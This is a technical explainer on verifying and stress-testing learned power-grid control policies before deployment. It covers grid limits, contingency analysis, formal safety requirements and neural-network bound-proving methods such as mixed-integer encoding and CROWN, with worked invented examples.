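# Verifying and stress testing learned grid control policies before deployment

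## What a learned policy does on the grid, and why it must be checked before it is connected

A power grid carries electricity from generators to the places that use it. Its high-voltage part, the transmission grid, is a mesh of lines and transformers that meet at substations, and a company called a system operator runs it from a control centre. A learned grid control policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps measurements of this grid to a control action, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or correcting a voltage. Anyone who wants to connect such a policy to a real grid must show that it will keep the grid within its limits, and a system operator or regulator must judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

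### Limits and flows

Engineers model a grid as buses joined by lines. A bus is a point where equipment connects at one common voltage. Generators inject power at some buses, and loads such as towns and factories draw it out at others. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the limits that an operator must respect everywhere and at all times.

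Every line and transformer has a thermal limit. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, and a hot line sags and may flash over to the ground. Equipment can tolerate a modest overload for a while, so it has a normal rating and a higher emergency rating. Researchers write a line's loading as ρ, the current divided by the thermal limit, and anything above 1 is an overload. Voltage has to stay between roughly 90 and 110 percent of its nominal value, because the grid can black out if it doesn't. Generation also has to match consumption at every moment. Frequency, which is nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when generation is short. According to Kelly and colleagues, a deviation of about 2 hertz would probably collapse a whole grid.

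Nobody can send power from a chosen generator to a chosen town. It spreads over all available paths as the physics dictates, and the AC power flow equations describe how. At each bus $i$,

$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}), \qquad Q_i = V_i \sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}).$$

Here $P_i$ is the real power injected at bus $i$, and $Q_i$ is the reactive power, which supports voltage. $V_i$ is the voltage magnitude, $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in voltage angle between two buses, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines. The equations are nonlinear, and software solves them by iteration.

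The DC approximation is, despite its name, a simplified model of alternating-current power flow. It assumes that voltage magnitudes are at their nominal values, that differences in voltage angle $\theta$ are small and that lines have no resistance. The flow on a line is then $P_{ij} = (\theta_i - \theta_j)/x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. This equation is linear and quick to solve. Kelly and colleagues think the approximation loses little accuracy when line loading is the only concern. However, it does not calculate voltage magnitudes, so a claim based on DC power flow alone cannot cover voltage limits.

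### How operators check the grid today

A contingency is the unplanned loss of one or more grid elements, such as a line, transformer or generator. Operators run the grid to the N-1 rule: it has to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, whichever that turns out to be. (Planners also study graver combinations, and the North American planning standard requires set performance for only some of them.)

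The check starts with a program called a state estimator, which turns raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. Contingency analysis software then removes one element from that picture, solves the power flow, records any limits that are exceeded, and puts the element back before removing the next. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that North American standards then required a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. Equipment has to stay within its normal ratings before a contingency and within its emergency ratings after one.

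ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a report in December 2025 on an incident in the Czech Republic. According to the report, the worst case on the dispatchers' list before the incident was the effect on a transformer at the Hradec substation if line V411 failed. The dispatchers had also rearranged the connections at another substation that morning.

A simulation of this kind covers only what its model contains. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European case in which a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two parts of a substation, opened and split the substation in two. Flows shifted, several lines overloaded, and the resulting cascade broke the system into two islands. The contingency was known, but the study models left it out because they represented each substation as a single point with no switches inside. This omission matters a lot for a policy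 that acts mainly by operating those switches.

### What the policies control, and how fast

Most published work concerns policies that give advice on topology and redispatch every few minutes. A topology action changes how the grid is connected by switching a line in or out or by splitting or joining a substation's busbars. Redispatch moves generation from one plant to another. Kelly and colleagues rank an operator's remedies by cost, with switching cheapest, then redispatch, then cutting off customers. But there are many switching actions to choose from. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports about 65,000 possible actions on a test grid of only 36 substations. A control room cannot simulate them all in time, and a learned policy can at least shorten the list.

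Other policies work over seconds to minutes, adjusting the voltage or dispatch setpoints (target values) that generators and voltage equipment follow. Frequency and emergency controllers must act less than a second after a severe fault, for instance by disconnecting some load to keep supplying the rest. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) cites research on learned controllers for voltage and load shedding, and Cassiadoro and colleagues mention an emergency controller under development at their laboratory.

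An operator who receives topology advice can run it through the contingency analysis software before acting on it. No one can review a sub-second control action before it takes effect, so nearly all the assurance work for a controller that acts this fast must be done before it goes live.

### How a policy is trained and what it computes

A policy learning by trial and error makes many mistakes, so it is trained in a simulator, usually Grid2Op, an open platform from the French operator RTE. Every five simulated minutes, the policy receives the state of the grid and returns an action, and the simulator computes the new flows. A line that stays above its limit for too long disconnects automatically, and the episode ends in failure if a load or generator loses its connection. By default, a policy may change one substation and one line per step. The simulator handles voltage and the balance of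 generation and load, so success in the standard Grid2Op competitions is evidence of little beyond a policy's ability to manage line loading.

In reinforcement learning, the training program gives a numerical reward after each step, for example for low line loadings, and adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The quantity is an average over the situations that the simulator happens to produce.

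In imitation learning, a network learns to copy a slower expert. In one widely reused design, the expert is a search program that simulates candidate actions and records the best one. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) adds an N-1 version of the search, which simulates each candidate action together with the loss of a line and prefers actions that keep the highest loading down in that event. A network trained on these examples only approximates them, so its own output still has to be checked. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) also uses variants of a 14-bus test grid with one line already out of service, but a policy that can cope with an existing outage is not necessarily prepared for the loss of another line.

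The network itself is simple arithmetic, repeated many times. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, use the standard form, which for a network with $K$ hidden layers amounts to

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_k = \max(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k,\ 0)\ \text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K, \qquad y = W_{K+1} z_K + b_{K+1}.$$

The input $x$ holds the measurements, and training sets the weights $W$ and offsets $b$. A unit that outputs the maximum of its input and zero is called a ReLU. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network is a linear function of its input, and the proof methods for such networks use this property. For a topology policy, $y$ typically holds one score per action, and the policy chooses the action with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the measurements, but the chosen action can change abruptly, so two nearly identical grid states can lead to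 different switching.

### One overload, step by step

In an invented example using the DC approximation, four strong lines and one weak line carry 700 MW between a western region and an eastern one. The weak line has twice the reactance of a strong one, so it carries 78 MW, half the 156 MW on each strong line. Each strong line has a normal rating of 290 MW and an emergency rating of 320 MW. The weak line has a normal rating of 95 MW and an emergency rating of 115 MW.

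Lightning takes out one strong line. The three remaining strong lines now carry 200 MW each, and the weak line carries 100 MW, which is above its normal rating but within its emergency rating. The grid has withstood the loss of one line, as the N-1 rule requires, and the policy must now return it to normal.

The measurement shows a loading of 1.05 on the weak line. The network gives "open the weak line" the highest score, so the policy opens it, and the 700 MW redistributes over the three strong lines, 233 MW on each. Five minutes later, the highest loading in the next measurement is 0.80, and the policy does nothing. The policy and the grid form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next measurements, and by every number in this loop the action worked.

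The trouble appears only if another strong line fails.

| Action | Highest loading now, against normal rating | After losing another strong line, against emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105% | 122% |
| Open the weak line | 80% | 109% |
| Open the weak line and move 70 MW of generation from west to east | 72% | 98% |

With the weak line open and no redispatch, two lines rated for 320 MW each would have to carry 350 MW each. If one trips, the other takes all 700 MW and soon trips too, leaving no line between the regions. Redispatching 70 MW avoids this but costs money, and a reward based on present loading and cost may well rank the option without redispatch higher. If second failures are rare in the training data, training will do little to correct that ranking.

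### Averages, rare cases and cascades

On a 14-bus grid, van der Sar and colleagues tested a trained agent that completed 78.6 percent of its episodes in ordinary conditions. When they added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines, the same agent completed none and survived on average 4.7 percent of the steps. An agent trained against the opponent also completed none. These results partly reflect how harsh the opponent is. Their survey cites earlier work which found that losing certain lines leaves this grid almost impossible to run, and it suggests using a more balanced opponent. Still, testing the first agent only in ordinary conditions would not have revealed its failure against the opponent.

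Agents of this type usually act only when some line's loading passes a threshold. In the same survey, networks trained at a threshold of 0.95 had a completion rate without an opponent of 78.6 percent when run at that threshold, 91.6 percent at 0.99 and 1.8 percent at 0.8. Testing the network without the rules around it would therefore give rather little information about the system that goes live.

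A high average score also gives less assurance than it seems to. A policy that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so if 99.99 percent are right, about ten are wrong. More basically, Stiasny and colleagues point out that a score on test data is a statistical quantity and gives no indication of behaviour at points outside the test. Testers also cannot try every case, because ten inputs with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and the 14-bus grid has twenty lines.

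One wrong action can start a cascade, because when an overloaded line trips, its flow moves to neighbouring lines, which may then trip too. On 4 November 2006 the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380 kV line to let a ship pass. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of the grid operators concerned, E.ON had brought the outage forward from the following night and told neighbouring operators very late. EPRG (2024), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, adds that E.ON judged the outage secure without an N-1 analysis, and that a later analysis showed it was not. Half an hour after the switching, a heavily loaded line set off an alarm at the neighbouring operator RWE. E.ON's staff coupled a busbar to reduce the current by 80 amperes, again without running a simulation first, but the current rose.

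Lines then tripped across the system, which split into three areas, according to ERGEG, the European regulators' group. More than 15 million households lost supply. The final report, as summarised by Modern Power Systems, concluded that nobody could have stopped the split once the cascade had begun. People made these decisions, not a learned policy. But coupling a busbar is an ordinary action for a topology policy, and a policy that runs every five minutes might not receive its next measurement until after the damage.

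Some checks must be finished before the policy is connected. The developer and the operator agree on the limits and on the operating envelope, meaning the loads, generation, topologies and disturbances for which they make any claim. They freeze one version of the policy network and its surrounding rules, carry out the proofs and tests on that version, and decide what takes over if someone switches the policy off. Trials on live data and pilots on real grids come after that. Other checks depend on the current state of the grid, so they happen during operation: whether that state lies inside the envelope, whether a proposed action passes a fresh N-1 simulation, and whether the operator wants to overrule it. The control room can do much of the checking for a policy that advises on topology, but almost none for an emergency controller that acts in under a second. For any policy, the earlier work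 must be revisited if the network is retrained or the grid changes.

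## Stating what must be shown: the system, the operating envelope and the limits

Before a grid policy can be verified, its safety requirement must be precise enough that a proof could establish it and a single counterexample could refute it. "The policy keeps the grid safe" is too vague to prove because it doesn't specify which grid, under what conditions or for how long. The requirement has to state the system, the operating envelope, the limits and the time horizon. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), which covers formal (mathematical) methods for neural networks, describes the verification procedure. An analyst models the system, writes the requirement in mathematical form, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

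### What counts as the system

The smallest possible system is the network alone. A developer might claim, for example, that a topology policy never recommends opening line 7 near a certain grid state:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad y_7(x) < \max_{j \ne 7}\, y_j(x).$$

Here $X$ contains all measurements within, say, 2 percent of that state, and $y_j$ is the network's score for action $j$. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2026) call this a step-wise claim. The tools for proving such claims are the most mature, partly because they need no model of the grid. But the claim doesn't cover how the chosen action affects the flows. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate.

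The deployed system usually also includes the threshold rule that triggers the network. A developer may add a filter that simulates each proposed action and blocks the bad ones, with a fallback for when it blocks them all. The requirement must then hold for the network, rule, filter and fallback together, and whether it does depends on the accuracy of the filter's grid model.

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the system more broadly still, to include the control room's response. A neural network opens lines to reduce wildfire risk, and the control room then redispatches generation to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The analysis therefore gives the load shed after the best possible response, and a control room that responded less well would shed more.

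Human approval is harder to include. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a dispatcher can accept a recommendation, ask for more information or look for another action. The cautious choice is to assume that the dispatcher accepts every recommendation. A developer who instead counts on dispatchers to catch bad advice needs evidence of how often they do.

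### The operating envelope

ISO/IEC call the set of possible inputs the "domain" and require that clearly defined attributes determine it. For a grid policy, these would include the range of each load and generator, the permitted topologies, the possible contingencies and the size of measurement errors.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, studied networks that compute operating points for grids of 57 to 793 buses. They let each load vary between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value. Loads in their training data tended to rise and fall together, but the proofs cover every combination in the range, including unlikely ones. When the researchers narrowed the range towards a single loading level, the proved worst-case violations fell almost to zero for the networks that set generators directly. A developer can therefore get a better result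 by narrowing the envelope, so a reviewer should read the envelope before the result.

Measurement errors need their own entry because the policy acts on measurements, while the limits apply to the grid's actual state. Tjhay and colleagues altered an agent's inputs by up to 10 percent, citing earlier findings that state estimation cannot detect changes of that size.

### Limits, time allowances and the horizon

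Each limit needs a number and a duration, such as how long a line may run above its normal rating. Grid2Op uses a single thermal limit per line, so a result obtained with that limit may not hold for an operator that uses two ratings.

Checking whether voltage stays within its band requires AC power flow. Checking the frequency band requires simulating how the grid moves from one state to the next, since neither DC nor AC power flow, as usually solved, gives the frequency after a disturbance. The operator must also state how much load, if any, may be lost after each kind of contingency.

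The worst-case violation measures how badly a limit can fail. For a quantity $c$, such as a voltage, with lower limit $\underline{c}$ and upper limit $\overline{c}$, it is

$$\nu^* = \max_{x \in X}\ \max\big(c(x)-\overline{c},\ \ \underline{c}-c(x),\ \ 0\big).$$

If $\nu^*$ is zero, the limit holds everywhere in the envelope.

The horizon is the period over which the limits must hold. For a policy that acts every five minutes, a one-day horizon is 288 steps.

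### A full requirement for a topology policy

The figures in this example are invented. The system is the network together with its threshold rule and action filter. At the start, every line is within its normal rating, the grid passes the N-1 check, and at most one line is out for maintenance. Over the next 24 hours, loads and generation stay within stated ranges, measurements are wrong by at most 2 percent, and any one line may fail at any moment. Under all these conditions, no line may exceed its emergency rating at any step:

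$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall w \in W,\ \forall t \in \{0,\dots,288\},\ \forall \ell:\quad \rho^{\mathrm{em}}_\ell(s_t) \le 1,$$

$$\text{where}\quad s_{t+1} = F\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t + e_t),\ d_t\big).$$

$S_0$ is the set of starting states, and $\rho^{\mathrm{em}}_\ell$ is the current on line $\ell$ divided by its emergency rating. The function $F$ is the grid model, and $\pi$ is the whole system just described, not only the network. At each step, $e_t$ is the measurement error and $d_t$ is the change in loads, generation or lines in service. $W$ contains every permitted sequence $w$ of these errors and changes.

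The normal rating comes with a time allowance, here 15 minutes. With $\rho_\ell$ as the loading against the normal rating, the condition for every line and every $t$ up to 286 is

$$\min(\rho_\ell(s_t),\ \rho_\ell(s_{t+1}),\ \rho_\ell(s_{t+2})) \le 1.$$

At least one of any three consecutive readings must be within the line's rating. A line can therefore exceed its rating for at most two readings in a row, so any overload lasts less than 15 minutes.

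The grid must also pass the N-1 check against emergency ratings, except in the 30 minutes after a line fails. In the earlier five-line example, this condition means that a policy can't pass by only opening the weak line and must also redispatch generation. Voltage and load-loss conditions take the same form.

### How ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines the properties

The standard distinguishes local properties, which hold around one sample input, from global properties, which hold over all possible inputs. The claim about line 7 is local, so proving it at a thousand sample states would not cover the states between them.

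Stability is the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change. ISO/IEC recommend a stability criterion for any decision-making by a neural network, and the criterion must hold throughout a stated domain, not just on a set of examples. They add that it suits domains where the right answer is known to be similar throughout. This qualification matters a lot for a topology policy, which should change its action when a line becomes overloaded. Requiring stability is sensible when only the measurement noise changes.

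Sensitivity measures how much the output varies, usually with a threshold on the variation. It suits a network that sets voltages or generator outputs. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. An engineer could use it to check that a recommendation to relieve a line depends mainly on flows near that line, though ISO/IEC accept that experts may disagree about the right ranking.

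Reachability concerns the network and its environment over many steps. The analyst specifies starting states and either failure states to avoid or goal states to reach. The analyst then checks whether the system can reach those failure or goal states if the environment is deterministic, or how likely it is to reach them if the environment is random. The topology requirement above is a reachability property in which any state that breaks a limit is a failure state.

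Tjhay and colleagues note that the standard lacks performance metrics for these properties. They defined scores for stability and reachability and measured them for a Grid2Op agent, but those scores cover only the episodes tested, while a criterion under the standard applies to a whole domain.

### Requirements that pass for the wrong reason

Suppose the envelope for the five-line example includes only topologies with every line in service. The operator takes one strong line out for maintenance and cuts the transfer from 700 to 650 MW, which leaves every line within its normal rating. If another strong line fails, the weak line has to carry 130 MW, 13 percent above its emergency rating. Even a correct proof for the grid with every line in service would not cover this case. Planned outages are routine, and one preceded the European cascade of 2006.

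A policy can also stay within a limit only because the simulation stopped. Tjhay and colleagues ran episodes of at most 8,064 steps, or 28 days, and counted the steps before a grid failure, so an agent would get the full count even if a line were overloaded at the last step and about to trip. If a blackout ends the episode early, an evaluator who checks only the recorded loadings can miss the failure, because the steps after the collapse contain no overload. The requirement should count a blackout as a violation and require the final state to lie in $S_0$. The same proof then covers the following day, provided that day's disturbances lie in $W$.

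A policy that never acts can meet some weak requirements. If no line in the envelope would overload without intervention, "do nothing" passes. It is also stable, since its output never changes. For the wildfire network of Chevalier and colleagues, a ceiling on load shed alone would favour leaving every line switched on, although the network's purpose is to switch risky lines off. Putting "do nothing" through the same proof or test as the learned policy reveals this weakness. If "do nothing" passes, the learned policy's own pass shows at most that it does no harm. In the five-line example, "do nothing" fails the full requirement because the weak line stays at 105 percent of its normal rating for longer than 15 minutes.

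### Proof, search and failure rate

A proof that a property holds covers every case in the operating envelope, under the stated model. The operator does not need to test individual cases for that property in that model, but still has to check that the model matches the real grid and detect when the grid leaves the envelope.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for a violation falsification. The search is conclusive only if it finds one. A single genuine violation shows that the policy does not meet the requirement, and the developer can use it to repair the policy or narrow the envelope. If the search finds nothing, the developer can report only where and how thoroughly it searched.

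Corso and colleagues treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task. The resulting claim might be that fewer than one day in 1,000 contains a violation, with 95 percent confidence. Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or worse, a test result this good would occur at most 5 percent of the time. An operator can compare such a rate with other risks. However, the claim applies only to days drawn from the same distribution as the test days, and it allows some failures, which could be severe.

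Proven and tested claims are easy to confuse. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) concerns a neural function for judging grid stability, not a control policy. It combines proofs on small systems with tests on medium ones, and concludes that the rigorous guarantee for medium systems "can be almost assured". The tests may well be good evidence, but they don't prove that the guarantee holds for medium systems.

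### Bounds on the worst case

Search and proof approach the worst-case violation from opposite sides. Any case that a search finds has a violation no larger than the worst, so it gives a lower bound. A proof gives a ceiling that no case can exceed:

$$\nu_{\text{found}} \le \nu^* \le \nu_{\text{proved}}.$$

Giraud and colleagues trained a network to predict every bus voltage on a 793-bus grid, with a training penalty on its proved worst-case violations. The largest voltage violation on 5,000 test samples was 0.05 of nominal voltage, and the proved ceiling was 0.35. The true worst case lies between these figures. The test result already shows that the network fails a requirement of no violations, so the ceiling is useful only for judging how severe they could be. A version trained without the penalty had a lower test maximum of 0.01, but its ceiling was 53 times nominal voltage. That ceiling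 is too loose to be useful, and it doesn't show that the network would ever produce a violation that large. On the 57-bus grid, the penalised network had a ceiling of zero on line-flow violations, which proves that the flows calculated from its predicted voltages stay within limits.

To find a ceiling on the violation, Giraud and colleagues use the proof tool to check whether the violation always stays below a trial value. If the tool proves that it does, they lower the ceiling, which is the upper end of their search interval, to that value. If the tool finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without finding one, they raise the lower end and try again. Because the lower end can rise without a counterexample, only the upper end of the final interval is guaranteed.

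Chevalier and colleagues found lower bounds on the worst case by using optimization to search for the loads and risk settings at which their neural network's switching would cause the most load shed. They did this for 12 combinations of grid and neural network. After rounding the switching decisions to on or off and solving the AC redispatch, they found between 1.15 and 3.6 times as much load shed as in the worst of 100 random samples. So random testing can badly understate the worst case, even on a 24-bus grid.

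Their lower bound could be too high. The control room responds to the switching with a redispatch, and if the solver misses the best one, it overstates the unavoidable loss. To check this, the researchers also solved a simplified version of the redispatch problem that cannot overstate the loss, and the results were almost identical. They left an upper bound to future work. On the 118-bus grid, they discarded random samples for which the redispatch had no solution, which they attribute to how they modelled the problem. An operator's requirement should count an unsolved case as a failure until someone shows otherwise.

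### Matching the method to the policy

Marzari and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every aim. Step-wise proofs scale best. Claims over many steps quickly become computationally demanding to verify and lack standard benchmarks. The table shows how these findings apply to grid policies.

| Kind of policy | What a proof can address | What search and sampling can add |
|---|---|---|
| Topology advice every few minutes | Whether a barred action can get the highest score near a given state | Violations over many steps, and failure rates |
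| Voltage or generator setpoints | Ceilings on limit violations over a range of loads | A lower bound that shows how loose the ceiling may be |
| Line switching followed by redispatch | A ceiling on load shed, which Chevalier and colleagues leave to future work | Loads and settings that cause high load shed |
| Fast frequency or emergency control | Whether a simplified dynamic model stays within safe states | Severe faults in a detailed dynamic simulation |
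| Policy with internal memory | Behaviour over a short, fixed sequence of inputs | Failures that depend on a long history |

The requirement is harder to write when the policy has memory. Identical measurements can lead to different actions after different histories, so the envelope must describe which histories are possible. Marzari and colleagues regard this as an open problem, because a set of internal states that is too broad includes some that no real history could produce, and the proof may then fail on a case that cannot happen.

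## Proving bounds on a neural network's output

Two methods can prove an upper bound on a network's worst-case violation when the grid is left out. Exact encoding rewrites the network as an optimization problem and solves it. Bound propagation passes ranges of values through the network, which is much faster but can give a bound higher than the true worst case.

A small invented policy shows how both work. It sets a generator's output in megawatts from one measurement $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

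$$g(x) = 85 + 40\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - 80\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

The command must never exceed 100 MW, and in this example it is always 85 MW. Both ReLUs output zero up to $x = 0.5$, and beyond that their terms cancel because $40(2x-1)$ equals $80(x-0.5)$. The cancellation is easy to spot by hand with two ReLUs but not with thousands, so the example tests whether each method can find it automatically.

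### Exact encoding

The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a kink. Optimization software can handle it with one extra variable $b$, which must be 0 or 1. Let $a$ be the number that enters the ReLU and $z$ the number that leaves it, and suppose that $a$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these constraints:

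$$z \ge a, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le a - l(1-b), \qquad z \le u\,b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $b = 0$, the second and fourth constraints force $z = 0$. If $b = 1$, the first and third force $z = a$. In each case, the other two constraints have no effect as long as $l$ and $u$ are true bounds. Engineers call this a big-M encoding because some versions use one large constant $M$ in place of both $u$ and $-l$.

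In the example, $2x-1$ runs from $-1$ to 1 and $x-0.5$ runs from $-0.5$ to 0.5. The mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is to maximize $85 + 40z_1 - 80z_2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, subject to

$$z_1 \ge 2x-1,\quad z_1 \ge 0,\quad z_1 \le 2x-1+(1-b_1),\quad z_1 \le b_1,$$

$$z_2 \ge x-0.5,\quad z_2 \ge 0,\quad z_2 \le x-0.5+0.5(1-b_2),\quad z_2 \le 0.5\,b_2.$$

Two binary variables give four cases.

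| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Possible $x$ | Command in MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 85 + 0 − 0 = 85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 85 + 40(2x − 1) − 80(x − 0.5) = 85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 only | 85 + 0 − 0 = 85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 only | 85 + 0 − 0 = 85 |

The maximum is 85 MW, so the limit holds with 15 MW to spare.

A solver rarely goes through every case. It first lets each $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem whose answer is never below the true maximum. The two upper constraints on $z_1$ become $z_1 \le 2x - b_1$ and $z_1 \le b_1$, which together allow $z_1$ to be as large as $x$. The highest command is then at $x = 0.5$, where $z_1 = 0.5$, $z_2 = 0$ and the total is $85 + 20 = 105$ MW. That exceeds the limit, so the solver sets $b_1$ to 0 and then to 1 and solves each smaller problem. Both have a maximum of 85 MW. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits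 a problem into cases until the bound on each case is tight enough to settle it.

While it runs, the solver keeps the highest command it has found and the lowest upper bound it has proved. The difference is the optimality gap. For networks that set generator outputs, *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) explains that when the gap is zero, the solver has found the exact worst-case violation and the loads that cause it. If the solver stops earlier, the upper bound is still valid, and the worst violation found so far is a lower bound on the true worst case.

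Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, apply the same encoding to networks that classify a grid state as safe or unsafe. They minimize the "safe" score minus the "unsafe" score over all inputs near a given state. If the minimum is above zero, with no optimality gap, the network classifies every input in that region as safe.

If the bounds $l$ and $u$ are too narrow, the MILP leaves out real inputs. For example, setting $u = 0.5$ for the first ReLU would exclude every $x$ above 0.75, so the "proof" would not cover a quarter of the envelope. Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding correct but make it harder to solve. With bounds of $-10$ and 10 on both ReLUs, the solver's first ceiling would be 285 MW instead of 105 MW.

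To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues fix any ReLU that stayed on, or stayed off, across all their training and test samples. But a ReLU that never switched in the samples may still switch elsewhere in the envelope. If it does, the MILP describes a slightly different network from the one that will be deployed. A reviewer should ask whether calculated bounds confirm that each ReLU the developer has fixed stays on, or stays off, throughout the envelope.

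### Bound propagation

Finding the exact answer for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that an early exact tool could need several hours for a network with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Bound propagation avoids these long computations by finding a range guaranteed to contain the output instead of the exact answer.

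The simplest version, interval bounds, works forwards through the network:

$$2x-1 \in [-1,\,1] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) \in [0,\,1],$$

$$x-0.5 \in [-0.5,\,0.5] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) \in [0,\,0.5],$$

$$g(x) \le 85 + 40 \times 1 - 80 \times 0 = 125.$$

This result is inconclusive because the ceiling of 125 exceeds the limit of 100. The calculation combines the first ReLU's highest output, which requires $x = 1$, with the second's lowest, which requires $x \le 0.5$, and no single measurement can meet both conditions.

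Linear relaxation keeps track of $x$. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be either negative or positive. For an undecided ReLU, two straight lines enclose the output:

$$\alpha\,a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through zero with any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. To get a ceiling on the command, the calculation uses the upper line where a ReLU has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. The first ReLU has weight $+40$ and the second has $-80$, so

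$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(2x-1+1) = x, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) \ge \alpha(x-0.5),$$

$$g(x) \le 85 + 40x - 80\alpha(x-0.5) = 85 + 40\alpha + (40-80\alpha)\,x.$$

The last expression is linear in $x$, so it is highest at one end of the range. It equals $85 + 40\alpha$ at $x = 0$ and $125 - 40\alpha$ at $x = 1$.

| Slope $\alpha$ | Value at $x=0$ | Value at $x=1$ | Ceiling in MW |
|---|---|---|---|
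| 0 | 85 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 1 | 125 | 85 | 125 |

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if $u$ is at least as large as $-l$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between that line and the ReLU. In the example, this gives a slope of 1 and a ceiling of 125, no better than interval bounds. An older rule, $u/(u-l)$, would give a slope of 0.5 and a ceiling of 105. But on image classifiers, CROWN proved safe margins up to 26 percent larger than the older rule did, so neither rule is best for every network.

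A later version, alpha-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to lower the ceiling. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid ceiling, so the adjustment can stop at any point without losing the guarantee. The lowest ceiling it can reach here is 105 MW, which is still inconclusive. The MILP solver's first ceiling is also 105 MW, because both calculations put the same straight-line limits on each ReLU.

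In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with the appropriate line, substitutes the formula for that layer's inputs and collects terms. It repeats these steps layer by layer until the expression contains only the measurements. The ranges $l$ and $u$ for each ReLU come from running the same procedure on the part of the network before it. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

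For a topology policy, the useful bound is on the difference between two actions' scores. Suppose "open line 7" can score anywhere from 0 to 5 and "do nothing" anywhere from 4 to 9. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which action scores higher. But the two scores may rise and fall together, with "do nothing" always ahead by 4, and bounding the difference can prove this.

### Splitting the envelope

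When a ceiling is inconclusive, the tool can split the inputs and bound each part separately. Splitting the example at $x = 0.5$ settles it. In the lower half,

$$2x-1 \in [-1,\,0], \quad x-0.5 \in [-0.5,\,0] \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) = 85 + 40 \times 0 - 80 \times 0 = 85.$$

In the upper half, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged:

$$2x-1 \in [0,\,1], \quad x-0.5 \in [0,\,0.5],$$

$$g(x) = 85 + 40(2x-1) - 80(x-0.5) = 85 + 80x - 40 - 80x + 40 = 85.$$

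No ReLU is undecided in either half, so the linear bounds are exact and the command never exceeds 85 MW. One split was enough because both ReLUs switch at the midpoint, which rarely happens in a real network. Interval bounds would still give 125 MW in the upper half because they treat the two ReLUs as independent. On a piece of width $w$ in that half, the interval upper bound is $85 + 80w$, so a tool that keeps halving the pieces would need four of width 0.125 to lower the bound to 95 MW.

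Splitting by input works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 10 measurements once gives 1,024 boxes, but doing the same for 100 gives about $10^{30}$, so it matters a lot which input is split. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that splits the input whose range times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest.

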